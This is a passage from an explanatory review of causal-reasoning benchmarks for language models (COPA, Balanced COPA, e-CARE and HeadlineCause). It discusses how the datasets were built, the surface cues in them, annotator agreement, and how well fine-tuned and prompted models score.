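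A model's accuracy on this test, s, also sets a minimum for how often it got both questions about a premise right. The share of premises with two right answers equals 2s − 1 plus the share with two wrong answers, so it is at least 2s − 1. A model with 73% accuracy, for example, must have answered both questions correctly for at least 46% of the premises.

Han and Wang tested BERT, RoBERTa and two similar later models, ALBERT and DeBERTa. The last column of the table shows results with a modified training method.

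| Model | COPA | BCOPA-CE | BCOPA-CE after balanced training | BCOPA-CE with changed training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-large | 69.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% |

BERT was close to chance, and DeBERTa, the best of the four models on COPA, lost 19 points. Faulty questions cannot explain the drop, because groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, got 99% right when the answer was COPA's original one and 100% when it was the newly written event.

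In one question that DeBERTa got wrong, a man's voice carries clearly through an auditorium. Asked for the cause, DeBERTa chose "Everyone heard him" over "He spoke into the microphone." It had answered correctly in COPA, where the other option was that he greeted the audience. Han and Wang blanked out one word at a time and found that DeBERTa's correct choice in COPA had depended mostly on "He" and "spoke", not on "microphone".

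Training on Balanced COPA, which was meant to make the models more robust, made three of them clearly worse at telling causes from effects. The mirrored pairs may explain this, because a model can answer them without detecting whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. To choose between a good mood and nervousness, for example, it only needs to detect whether the woman hummed or trembled. Balanced COPA removes one shortcut and gives the model twice as much practice at judging which answer is more closely related to the premise.

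The changed training method adds a penalty. For each training question, it also shows the model the two sentences in reverse order, as if the question had asked for an effect instead of a cause, or the other way round. Neither alternative should then be a good answer, so the method penalises the model for preferring one. The quantity the training tries to minimise is:

L = (1 − λ) × L_answer + λ × (z₀ − z₁)²

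Here L_answer is the usual penalty for wrong answers, z₀ and z₁ are the model's scores for the two alternatives in reverse order, and λ is 0.01. The assumption behind this sometimes fails, as with the unconscious man, whose stolen wallet is a good answer to the reversed question. Even so, RoBERTa's score rose from 73.0% to 83.9% on BCOPA-CE and from 86.3% to 87.7% on ordinary COPA.

This improvement came from a penalty that used the same 500 COPA questions and supplied no new facts about causes. RoBERTa must therefore already have had much of the information it needed to tell causes from effects. Ordinary fine-tuning had not taught it to use that information, presumably because COPA so rarely requires it. The low BCOPA-CE scores after ordinary fine-tuning may therefore understate what the models could do.

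### Training on causal knowledge

Hosseini, Broniatowski and Diab (2021), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification*, tried to improve the models by training them on more causal text. They used GLUCOSE, a collection of causal explanations of events, feelings and motives in short stories. They turned its entries into sentences and gave RoBERTa-large more of its usual gap-filling training on them before fine-tuning it on COPA. Its score on BCOPA-CE rose from 56.5% to 66.1%. When they instead used only the entries about events from ATOMIC, a larger collection of everyday knowledge, the score rose to 64.2%.

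At first, Hosseini and colleagues did not tell their models whether a question asked for a cause or an effect. Scores were close to chance because the two questions about each premise are otherwise identical. When the researchers added "It is because" or "As a result" to the input, the models with extra training outscored those without it. Some of the gain from ATOMIC may come from familiarity with this phrasing, because one of its sentence templates begins "as a result".

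RoBERTa-large can also score well above 56.5% without extra causal training. Han and Wang got 73.0% from it that way, more than the 66.1% it reached here after training on GLUCOSE. On ordinary COPA, Hosseini and colleagues' RoBERTa averaged only 74.1% without GLUCOSE, with large differences between training runs, while three other teams got between 86% and 90%. Some of the runs probably failed, as often happens when a large model is fine-tuned on a few hundred examples. Han and Wang left such runs out of their averages. Training on GLUCOSE raised the COPA score to 85.7%, about the low end of what successful runs score, so it may mainly have made fine-tuning more reliable.

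Li and colleagues started from a stronger baseline and found smaller gains. They took 100,000 cause-effect pairs from web text and trained models to rank each real pair above pairs with a randomly substituted cause or effect. When the models were then fine-tuned on COPA, this extra training raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.9%, and the smaller RoBERTa-base's from 80.5% to 85.4%.

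Their most informative result about cues came from models trained on the web pairs but never on COPA. RoBERTa-large scored 82.2% on COPA, and ALBERT-xxlarge scored 86.4%. These models could not have learned wording cues from COPA's training questions, yet they did nearly as well as some fine-tuned models. But relatedness could still account for much of their success, since a randomly substituted cause is usually unrelated to the effect.

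### Prompted models

There seem to be no published scores on BCOPA-CE, or on the easy and hard questions, for prompted models released between 2024 and 2026. Roemmele and Gordon got 97.6% from Llama 2 70B on the original questions, without controlling for cues. A model that is shown four solved examples has little chance to learn which small words mark COPA's right answers, unless its pretraining data included the questions. It is much less certain whether the model would have chosen a true cause over a true effect.

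The one recent use of Balanced COPA does not show whether the leading models of 2026 rely on cues in the wording, because it tested far weaker models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, used Balanced COPA to compare two methods of training research models with up to 9 billion parameters. Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on Balanced COPA* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists their scores as between 61.2% and 70.7%, well below RoBERTa's score after fine-tuning in 2019.

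The missing tests would be simple to run. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapts the alternatives-only test to prompted models by listing the lettered choices without the question, though it does this with multiple-choice tests other than COPA. BCOPA-CE needs no adaptation, because the prompt can specify whether to choose the cause or the effect.

Newer studies test whether prompted models can tell which event caused the other. In *ACCESS* (2025), a model sees two events and must say whether x caused y, y caused x, or neither. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did best, but its accuracy was modest. *ExpliCa* (2025) found that models tended to confuse causal order with order in time, and that their answers were influenced by which event the text mentioned first. Even the best models struggled to reach 80% accuracy. Both studies used models that are now out of date. *CausalFlip* (2026) addresses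 the worry about relatedness more directly. Its training questions are worded in a way that can lead a model to the wrong answer if it matches by similarity.

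## e-CARE: causal questions with written explanations

COPA's answer key gives the better of two alternatives but no reason for the choice. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) published *e-CARE*, a much larger test that adds a general principle to each question. They give the example of a rock that dissolves in hydrochloric acid. Someone who concludes from this that acid is corrosive can also predict what sulphuric acid will do to rust, which they couldn't do from the fact about the rock alone. They think a model that understands a causal link should be able to state the principle behind it.

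e-CARE has 21,324 questions: 14,928 for training, 2,132 for development and 4,264 for the final test. As in COPA, each question has a premise and two alternatives. The larger test set makes scores more precise. For an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about two on COPA.

### Starting from the explanation

Du and colleagues collected the explanations first and had people write questions to fit them. The explanations came from GenericsKB, a collection of general statements found in existing texts, such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere." The researchers kept the 1% with the highest quality ratings, then dropped statements that were long or complex, named particular people or things, or only classified something, such as the statement that monkeys are mammals. This left 19,746 statements.

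One to three annotators received each statement and tried to think of a cause and an effect that it would explain. They could decline if nothing came to mind. A random draw decided whether the question would ask for the cause or the effect, and the same annotator then wrote a false alternative. It had to be as close as possible to the true one, but annotators could not simply add "not" or write something that was itself a likely cause or effect. For example, if Jerry has cancer and the right answer is that he consulted many oncologists, the false one can't be that he consulted many herbalists, because cancer patients do that too.

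In one e-CARE question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. The possible effects are that his fingers feel burnt immediately or that the block "keeps the same". The explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor. This is part of the cause, because Tom could have held the block for longer if it had conducted heat badly. But a model can answer without knowing anything about copper, because "fire" is associated with "burnt" and things held in a fire rarely stay the same.

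The same statement about copper explains the answer to another question, in which a computer doesn't shed heat well. The two choices are that the designers add copper tubes or that they put the computer in ice water. Conductivity matters more here, but it doesn't explain why ice water is a bad idea. To reject that choice, a model has to know that water can damage electronics.

Some of the explanations explain very little. In one case, pneumonia spreads through an area and many people die of it. The explanation is that pneumonia is the most common infectious disease leading to death, which doesn't explain how pneumonia kills people. Volunteers who checked 200 explanations judged 89.5% valid on average.

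Du and colleagues count 13,048 different explanations in the whole dataset, but the counts for its three parts add up to 16,407, so some explanations must be shared by questions in more than one part. A fine-tuned model might train on the question about copper tubes and be tested on the one about the copper block. This overlap could fairly test whether the model has learned a principle, but it could also help a model that has only learned which words tend to appear with "copper".

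### Replacing the easy alternatives

Annotators can leave surface cues without noticing, as COPA's author did. Du and colleagues tried to remove them with *adversarial filtering*, which uses a model to find false alternatives that are too easy to reject and replaces them. Each round works as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a part to revise.
2. Fine-tune RoBERTa-base on the training part.
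3. For each question in the other part, draw 20 more false alternatives at random from those written for other questions.
4. Have the model score each candidate together with the premise, and find the one it has most trouble telling apart from the right answer.
5. Substitute that candidate for the current false alternative, with a probability that starts near 1 and falls in later rounds.

The researchers ran this for 25 rounds. (Read literally, their published formula would select the easiest candidate instead of the hardest, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear.)

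Because RoBERTa-base sees the premise, the filter removes any false alternative that the model can easily reject, whether from surface cues or for good causal reasons. The filter can also create bad questions. Each replacement was written to be false for some other premise, and the filter favours those that a model scores as plausible for this one, so some may actually be plausible.

Du and colleagues checked the finished questions by giving 200 of them to human raters, three per question. The raters got 92% right, compared with 99% or 100% on COPA after the disputed questions had been replaced. Unlike the models, the e-CARE raters could also answer "None of the above". A rater who chose that option was marked wrong, even if they would have picked the right alternative when forced to choose. People would therefore probably score somewhat above 92% in the format the models faced.

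### What remains in the alternatives

To check whether the filtering had worked, Du and colleagues tested three models on the alternatives alone, without the premise. RoBERTa chose correctly on 56.4% of the test questions, GPT-2 (OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3) on 56.3% and BERT on 54.5%, compared with 50.1% for random guessing. They conclude that "a model must understand the causal relationship between the premise and hypothesis" ("hypothesis" is their word for an alternative).

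The alternatives still contain weak cues. Without the premises, RoBERTa got about 270 more questions right than expected from guessing, and luck alone would rarely produce a surplus of more than 65. With the premises, it scored 70.7%, about 21 points above chance. Cues in the alternatives could account for up to six of those points.

e-CARE still seems cleaner than COPA in this respect. RoBERTa-large scored 59.6% on COPA's alternatives alone after training on only 500 questions, while e-CARE offers about 30 times as many questions from which to learn its cues. The comparison is rough, because the e-CARE model was the smaller version of RoBERTa.

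Even a score of exactly 50% would not justify the word "must", because a model could still choose an answer by matching "fire" with "burnt". It could also rely on memory, especially since e-CARE's questions were based on published statements. The web text used to train a model probably includes many statements that copper conducts heat.

*CALM-Bench* (Dalal, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2023), a collection of six tests that includes COPA and e-CARE, quotes an e-CARE question that is harder to answer by association. The premise is that a city is determined to control air pollution, and the task is to choose the effect. The right answer is that people have to reduce the number of cars, and the wrong one is that pollution has increased. Increased pollution is closely related to the premise but is a likely cause of the city's decision, so a model that ignores the direction of causation could easily choose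 it. Du and colleagues did not ask annotators to pair a cause with an effect in the answer choices, and they don't report how many questions have such a pair.

### Scores from 2022 to 2025

Du and colleagues fine-tuned six models, all in their base sizes.

| Model | Alternatives only | Full question |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 56.30% | 69.51% |
| RoBERTa | 56.42% | 70.73% |
| BART | – | 71.65% |
| XLNet | – | 74.58% |
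| ALBERT | – | 74.60% |
| BERT | 54.45% | 75.38% |
| People (with "None of the above") | – | 92.00% |

These figures come from the researchers' table, where BERT is the best model. In the text, however, they write that ALBERT was best, with 73.86%, a number that isn't in the table. The table is probably right about BERT, since *CALM-Bench* reports 76% for BERT-base on e-CARE's development questions.

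BERT surprisingly beat RoBERTa by nearly five points, even though RoBERTa did consistently better on COPA. The filter may be the reason, because it used RoBERTa-base to pick false alternatives that were hard for that model to reject. The finished test therefore probably contains many false sentences that this model in particular tends to accept. If so, RoBERTa's 70.73% understates how well a model of its kind can do, which matters because researchers later used that score as a baseline for ChatGPT.

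Du and colleagues also report that ALBERT scored 86.0% on COPA, far above its e-CARE score. e-CARE is probably harder because of the filtering and because many of its questions need specialised knowledge. In one, a doctor treats a bacterial infection by raising the level of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down the walls of bacteria. A model may get this wrong because it lacks information about lysozyme, even if it understands causes well. Du and colleagues instead attribute the gap to COPA's small size and surface cues. Neither explanation is convincing, because a small test makes scores less certain, not higher, and the experiments with Balanced COPA suggest that cues added only a few points.

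Training on e-CARE can improve results on other tests. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on e-CARE before COPA, its COPA score rose from 70.4% to 75.4%. *CALM-Bench* reports a larger gain, from 64% to 77%. But it also reports that training first on aNLI, a test of choosing the best explanation for a pair of observations, raised the COPA score from 64% to 75%, and that e-CARE training lowered BERT's results on three of the other four tests. Much of the benefit for COPA may come from extra training in choosing between two sentences, since COPA has so few training questions.

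Models that only receive a prompt have since overtaken all six of these fine-tuned models. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports 68.4% for Llama 2, 77.8% for Llama 3, 81.4% for GPT-3.5 and 86.1% for Claude 3 Opus, which got 99.1% on COPA in the same study. Wizwand's *Causal Reasoning on e-CARE* lists 82.8% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt and 86.9% with an added method called SE-GPT. *Cause and Effect* (Ashwani, Mannuru and colleagues, 2024) reports 85.9% for its own method, but it divides the data differently and wrongly describes e-CARE as a set of medical narratives.

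All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do. They do show that e-CARE could still separate models after COPA no longer could, though only up to a point. The human figure of 92% comes from only 200 questions, with a standard error of about two points, and some of the remaining 8% must be due to faulty questions. A model that scored 95% might be better at causal reasoning than one that scored 92%, or only better at guessing which answer the annotators intended.

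Models may also have been trained on the questions, which have been public since February 2022, according to the dataset's website, *e-CARE* (2022). The answers to the test questions are private, which makes them harder to memorise, but some researchers therefore score their models on the development questions, whose answers anyone can download.

### Scoring a written explanation

e-CARE's other task gives a model a cause and its correct effect and asks for the reason behind the link. Du and colleagues trained two models to do this, GPT-2 and an older kind of neural network called a GRU. Three people then judged 200 explanations from each. They accepted 20% of GPT-2's explanations and none of the GRU's. In one case, Tom wanted to prevent cancer and a doctor told him to eat more foods containing vitamin C. GPT-2's explanation was that vitamin C is an amino acid found in many foods. This is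 false, and it would explain nothing about cancer if it were true.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores that compare a text with a reference. BLEU measures roughly how much of the new text also appears in the reference, and ROUGE how much of the reference appears in the new text. Both penalise a good explanation that uses different words. Du and colleagues therefore proposed the causal explanation quality score, or CEQ, which needs no reference. It measures how much an explanation strengthens the apparent link between cause and effect:

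CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

Here C is the cause, E the effect and X the explanation, and cs stands for causal strength, which in theory runs from 0 to 1. To find the strength with the explanation included, the method adds the explanation's words first to the cause and then to the effect, and keeps the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

The strengths come from Luo and colleagues' counts of causal word pairs. For a single pair of words, one from the cause and one from the effect,

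cs(w₁, w₂) = Count(w₁, w₂) / (Count(w₁) × Count(w₂)^0.66)

The method adds up these values for every such pair and divides by the total number of words in the cause and effect.

Suppose a cause has four words and an effect has three, and the values for their word pairs add up to 0.7. The causal strength is then 0.7/7, or 0.10. Adding a three-word explanation to the cause creates new pairs with the effect. If their values add up to 0.8, the strength rises to 1.5/10, or 0.15. The CEQ is the increase, 0.05, assuming that adding the explanation to the effect instead gives a lower strength.

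This calculation doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. "Copper is not a good thermal conductor" is false and would make Tom's burn harder to explain, but it would get nearly the same CEQ as the true statement because the two differ only by the word "not".

CEQ also correlates only weakly with human ratings. The correlation was 0.247, which means that CEQ accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for BLEU and ROUGE were even lower, at 0.032 and 0.021. The CEQ result is statistically significant, and Du and colleagues take it as evidence that CEQ works. But the reported significance levels imply that the calculation used only about 100 explanations, in which case the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.42. GPT-2's average CEQ is also uncertain, since one table gives it as 0.105 and another, for what seems to be the same model,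 as 0.035.

### From 20% to 85% valid

Models' explanations improved quickly after GPT-2. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023), Gao, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned two newer models on e-CARE's explanations and prompted several OpenAI models that had not been fine-tuned on them. They judged 100 explanations from each OpenAI model and took the figures for the GRU, GPT-2 and e-CARE's own explanations from the earlier study.

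| Source of explanation | Fine-tuned on e-CARE | Judged valid | BLEU |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GRU | yes | 0% | 18.7 |
| GPT-2 | yes | 20% | 32.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | yes | 63% | 40.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | yes | 66% | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | no | 82% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | no | 85% | 6.5 |
| e-CARE's own explanations | – | 89.5% | 35.5 |

BLEU is a poor measure of whether these explanations are valid, since it ranks the GRU, which gave no valid explanations, well above GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found that the OpenAI models wrote longer and more detailed explanations than e-CARE's short statements, which lowers their BLEU scores. LLaMA and FLAN-T5 had learned to write short ones, which often just repeated the events they were supposed to explain.

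The rise from 20% to 85% is far too large to be explained by a difference in judges. The remaining gap between GPT-4 and e-CARE's own explanations could be due to chance, because the samples were small. But GPT-4 had not necessarily caught up with people. The 89.5% usually described as human performance is the score for statements from GenericsKB, which were not written as explanations. Annotators fitted a cause and an effect to each statement. People shown the cause and effect and asked why one led to the other might well do better.

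### Whether a good explanation shows understanding

Gao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is a good causal explainer but not a good causal reasoner. Both can be true because, in the explanation task, the model is told that the cause led to the effect. It only has to find a general fact that connects them, and it might do the same for a pair of events with no causal link.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 to explain each of the two alternatives in a question as if it were correct. Each explanation had to be a chain of if-then steps, which the researchers translated into a logic-programming language so that a program could check whether the steps led from cause to effect. Explanations of wrong answers passed this check about as often as explanations of right answers. Choosing an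 alternative by this criterion alone gave 54% accuracy on 500 e-CARE questions, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Other features were more informative. Explanations of wrong answers tended to have more steps, more new concepts and more hedging words such as "might". The researchers combined these features with the logic check and a measure of how well each step followed from the one before, then chose the alternative whose explanation scored higher. This gave the right answer for 74% of the questions with explanations from GPT-3.5, 70% with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 73% with the 7-billion-parameter version.

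The way a model explains a claim is therefore a fair guide to whether the claim is true. But the method doesn't check facts, and its 74% is lower than the 81.4% that GPT-3.5 scored in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* by answering directly. GPT-3.5 was also poor at judging its own explanations. When the researchers asked it to choose the better of its explanations for the right and wrong answers, it picked the one for the right answer only 43% of the time. Human judges picked that one 90% of the time, but they were the researchers themselves and could have worked out the answer without the explanations.

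There is also little sign that explaining helps models answer e-CARE questions. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared models' direct answers with their answers after reasoning in writing. Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 86.1% to 86.4%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 81.4% to 80.2%. Giving the models general facts retrieved from a small knowledge base did not help either, and lowered Claude's score to 83.6%. Perhaps the models already knew the relevant facts, or the search often returned irrelevant ones.

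Du and colleagues found that learning to explain helped. They trained one version of GPT-2 to answer the questions and then explain its answers, and compared it with versions trained on only one task. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 71.1%, and the share of valid explanations from 20% to 26.5%. The combined model also lost slightly less accuracy when the researchers disturbed its internal representations of the words, 5.5 points instead of 6.4. They attribute these gains to a deeper understanding of causes. However, the combined model went through the training questions five times and the answer-only model three times, so the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training. Extra training can't account for the better explanations, because the explanation-only model had ten passes, but with 200 explanations from each model, that difference could be due to chance.

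A valid explanation is still some evidence. GPT-4 evidently has many of the general facts that e-CARE draws on and can match them to particular events, which GPT-2 mostly could not. A stronger test would check whether a model uses the fact it cites. If its explanation for Tom's burned fingers is that copper conducts heat well, it should predict a slower burn from a block of a material that conducts heat badly, and no burn if Tom holds the copper with long wooden tongs.

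## HeadlineCause: whether one news event led to another

*HeadlineCause* (Gusev and Tikhonov, 2021) contains 5,416 English and 9,553 Russian pairs of real news headlines. For each pair, a model must say whether the first event caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither. The model therefore has to decide whether there is a causal link, which COPA and e-CARE never require because their options always include a correct cause or effect.

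The researchers wanted to help news aggregators recognise when two stories report the same event, when one reports a consequence of the other, and when a new story makes an older one obsolete. They used headlines without the articles because a headline usually reports a single event.

HeadlineCause has a version with seven labels and a simpler one with three. The table shows how the two sets of labels correspond for a pair of headlines, A and B, and how many English pairs have each of the seven labels.

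| Seven-class label | Three-class label | English pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| A caused B | A caused B | 428 |
| A led to B, which refutes A | A caused B | 61 |
| B caused A | B caused A | 386 |
| B led to A, which refutes B | B caused A | 34 |
| Same event | No causal link | 254 |
| Linked in some other way | No causal link | 813 |
| Not linked | No causal link | 536 |

### What counts as a cause

Gusev and Tikhonov count the first headline as a cause of the second if the second is "impossible without the first one". They chose this standard, which defines a necessary cause, partly because it was simple enough for crowdworkers to apply.

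HeadlineCause gives the example of "Oklahoma spent $2 million on malaria drug touted by Trump", followed by "Gov. Kevin Stitt defends $2 million purchase of malaria drug touted by Trump". If the state had not bought the drug, the governor would have had no purchase to defend, so the pair meets the definition. The purchase was not a sufficient cause, because governors don't publicly defend most of what their states buy. Presumably somebody had criticised this purchase, and the criticism was a more immediate cause.

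A model can get this pair right without knowing anything about Oklahoma or malaria drugs. It mostly needs to know what "defends" means, because a purchase must have been made or planned before anyone can defend it. The question about the hammer and the broken toe, by contrast, requires knowing what hammers do to toes.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because most events could have had a different cause. For example, burning oil instead of toast could have set off the smoke alarm. Workers presumably took "impossible" to mean that the second event would not have happened without the first. The definition is also too loose. It would count a headline about Stitt's election as a cause of his defending the purchase, because he could not have defended it as governor without first winning.

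Refutations pose a different problem. In one pair, a report that Microsoft is acquiring the company MicroVision leads to a headline in which Microsoft denies it. If the denial is true, the acquisition never happened, so the report of it must have caused the denial. Gusev and Tikhonov also mention changing death tolls as a common kind of refutation. A report of twelve deaths makes an earlier report of nine obsolete but doesn't depend on it, so the pair fails their definition of causation. The three-class version still counts all refutations as causal. The effect is small, since refutations make up only about 10% of the causal English pairs in the seven-class version.

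Some other labels are debatable too. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, reprint a pair from the training data about a proposal by Indian tax officers to tax the very rich during the pandemic. In one headline the government dismisses the proposal, and in the other 50 officers face an inquiry for suggesting higher taxes. According to the label, the first event caused the second. But both look like reactions to the proposal, and the government could have started an inquiry without first dismissing the idea in public. One might defend the label under the definition by reasoning that without the proposal there would have been no dismissal and no inquiry, but Lewis's account rules out this kind of backtracking.

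### Choosing the pairs

Two headlines picked at random from a news archive are almost never cause and effect, so Gusev and Tikhonov looked for pairs that were more likely to be. They mainly paired headlines from articles that linked to each other or came from the same website. They also paired headlines with similar meanings, which they found using a program that turns each headline into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. When an early model kept linking similar events in different places, they added more pairs of that kind. They acknowledge that they followed no fixed scheme for choosing pairs.

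In 87% of the 10,078 English pairs collected for HeadlineCause, one article linked to the other, so most of the non-causal pairs are still related in some way. Only 536 of the 1,603 non-causal English pairs in the seven-class version have no connection. A model therefore can't do well just by checking whether two headlines are about the same subject.

The researchers then removed pairs in which the supposed cause was published after its effect, including 981 English pairs. Some of these labels may have been correct, because one outlet can report a cause after another has reported the effect. The direction of causation in the finished data therefore follows the order of publication. The dataset includes publication times, so a fair test has to hide them from the model.

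HeadlineCause is split by date, with the earliest 80% of pairs used for training, the next 10% for development and the last 10% for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HeadlineCause* lists 542 pairs in the English test set for the three-class version and 252 for the seven-class version. With a random split, a model might be trained on one pair about Oklahoma's drug purchase and tested on another. The date split makes this less likely, but the English headlines all date from October 2019 to May 2020, so long-running stories such as the pandemic probably appear in both the training and test sets. The split also can't prevent a model's general training data from including later news about the same events.

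### Ten votes per pair

Ten workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka labelled each pair. They first had to score at least 80% on an exam, and the researchers kept checking them with questions whose answers were known. The 180 workers on the English pairs came most often from India, Kenya and the Philippines. Gusev and Tikhonov think most were not native speakers. The average pay was about $1.13 an hour.

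A pair stayed in the dataset only if at least seven of the ten workers chose the same label. The table shows the votes on the three-class labels before the researchers checked publication times.

| Workers who chose the winning label | English pairs | Russian pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 966 (10%) | 5,379 (46%) |
| 9 | 1,476 (14%) | 2,058 (18%) |
| 8 | 1,568 (16%) | 1,384 (12%) |
| 7 | 1,703 (17%) | 1,059 (9%) |
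| 6 or fewer (dropped) | 4,365 (43%) | 1,769 (15%) |

Gusev and Tikhonov report agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two raters disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the headline pairs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, as is the kappa that Gordon and colleagues used for COPA, where they reported 0.965. For example, if raters disagree 41% of the time and would disagree 58% of the time after shuffling, alpha is 1 − 0.41/0.58, or 0.29.

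Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.289 for the English pairs and 0.598 for the Russian ones. Dropping the disputed pairs raised the English alpha only to 0.458, partly because the rule for keeping a pair allowed a lot of disagreement. In 30% of the remaining pairs, three of the ten workers had not chosen the winning label.

Gusev and Tikhonov suggest that the English workers were more varied and that the English headlines mentioned more local people and places. But trained annotators also find such judgements difficult. For *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues had five annotators decide whether sentences from protest news contained a causal relation. They discussed disagreements and revised the guidelines after each round, yet overall alpha was only about 0.35. One of the corpus's tests for causation was milder than HeadlineCause's definition,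 because it ruled out a cause only if the effect was equally likely without it.

The 70% rule makes the remaining test easier. COPA's makers replaced 2.6% of their questions because of disagreement, while Gusev and Tikhonov dropped 43% of their English pairs. They found that a fine-tuned model's accuracy rose almost linearly with the workers' agreement, and they concede that their method may have left only simple pairs. Some pairs were no doubt dropped because the headlines were confusing or workers voted carelessly. Others probably had a partial cause, which only some workers counted. *CRAB* (2023) tests such cases by grading the strength of causal links between news events. On it, GPT-4, now an old model, scored only 38.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed answers and false alarms.

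### Cues in the headlines

While collecting data, Gusev and Tikhonov noticed that their models classified some headlines as causes without using the other headline in the pair. The same could easily happen with effects, since a headline in which somebody "denies" or "defends" something usually follows an earlier story. To counter this, they trained a classifier on single headlines to estimate how likely each was to be a cause or an effect. They then looked for non-causal pairs containing the headlines with the strongest cues, and had workers label those pairs too.

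This should have weakened the cues, because headlines that look like causes now also appear in pairs with no causal link. But the researchers don't report how well a model can do on the finished dataset when it is given only one headline from each pair. That would be the closest equivalent of the alternatives-only tests on COPA and e-CARE.

HeadlineCause reports a baseline that sees both headlines but uses only word counts, with more weight on rarer words. The baseline's ROC AUC was 62% in English and 71% in Russian, and the paper concludes from this that there are no huge leaks.

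*ROC AUC* measures how well a model ranks causal pairs above non-causal ones. The model gives each pair a score, and a threshold determines which pairs it labels as causal. Lowering the threshold catches more of the causal pairs but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of causal pairs caught against the share of non-causal pairs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, which works out as:

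AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a randomly chosen causal pair and s₋ that of a randomly chosen non-causal pair. The English test set has 121 causal and 421 non-causal pairs, which gives 121 × 421 = 50,941 possible comparisons between a causal and a non-causal pair. An AUC of 62% means the baseline scored the causal pair higher in about 31,600 of these, counting ties as half. A model that always answers "no" gives every pair the same score, so its AUC is 50% no matter how many pairs are non-causal.

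An AUC of 62% suggests that individual words help only a little in predicting the answer. But word counts are a weak check because they miss patterns that depend on both headlines. For example, the two Oklahoma headlines are nearly identical except that one adds "defends". A stronger model could learn that when one headline nearly repeats the other and adds a verb of reaction, it is usually the effect. Shared words alone would not be enough, because two reports of the same event also share many words, as in a pair where both headlines say that Apple has bought the company NextVR.

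### 89.4%, against 77.7% for always saying no

The researchers' main model was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model based on RoBERTa. They fine-tuned its larger version on the English and Russian pairs together and averaged the results of three training runs. The table compares its accuracy on the English test pairs with the constant-answer score.

| | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---:|---:|
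| Test pairs | 542 | 252 |
| Pairs with the most common label | 421 | 68 |
| Constant-answer score | 77.7% | 27.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 89.4% | 83.5% |

In the three-class version, always answering "no" is right for 421 of the 542 pairs, or 77.7%. XLM-RoBERTa scored 89.4%, which is 11.7 points higher, or about 63 more pairs. That is far more than luck would explain, given a standard error of about 1.3 points, but it is a much smaller achievement than 89.4% alone suggests.

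The model did better on non-causal pairs than on causal ones. Its F1 score was 94.1% for pairs with no causal link, 75.2% when the first event caused the second, and 70.0% when the second caused the first. If it used each label about as often as the label occurs, these scores are also the shares of pairs it got right, and together they give almost exactly the reported accuracy. On that assumption, it got about 73% of the causal pairs right, including the direction. The average of this and its 94% on non-causal pairs is about 83%, compared with 50% for always answering "no". Its ROC AUC, which ignores direction, was 96.3%.

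The result on seven classes is more impressive. The most common label covers only 27% of the pairs, yet XLM-RoBERTa got 83.5% right. But the pairs were also easier, because at least seven of the ten workers had to agree on one of seven labels instead of three, and only about a quarter of the English pairs were kept. The model's F1 score for cases where the first event caused the second was 94.3%, compared with 75.2% in the three-class version, even though it had more labels to choose from. It did badly on refutations, but the test set contains only 13, too few to judge.

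Gusev and Tikhonov report no human accuracy, but it can be estimated from their vote counts. On the English pairs that met the 70% rule, the average worker chose the winning three-class label 83% of the time. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher, at 89.4%, although the test set is only a tenth of those pairs. This doesn't make the model better than people at recognising causes, because it learned to predict what most of ten people would say, and one worker's careless mistake seldom changes a majority.

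The researchers also trained GPT-2 to write a headline for a possible effect of a given event. When the event was an armed protest inside Michigan's state capitol, one headline reasonably said that police had made more arrests, but another said that the protesters had both demanded and condemned a lockdown. The model stayed on topic but did not reliably produce a sensible effect.

### Swapping the headlines

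If the event in one headline caused the event in the other, swapping the headlines should reverse the model's answer. XLM-RoBERTa failed this test on 22.0% of the causal English pairs and 12.2% of the Russian ones. It failed on only 2.8% of the non-causal English pairs, where the answer should stay the same.

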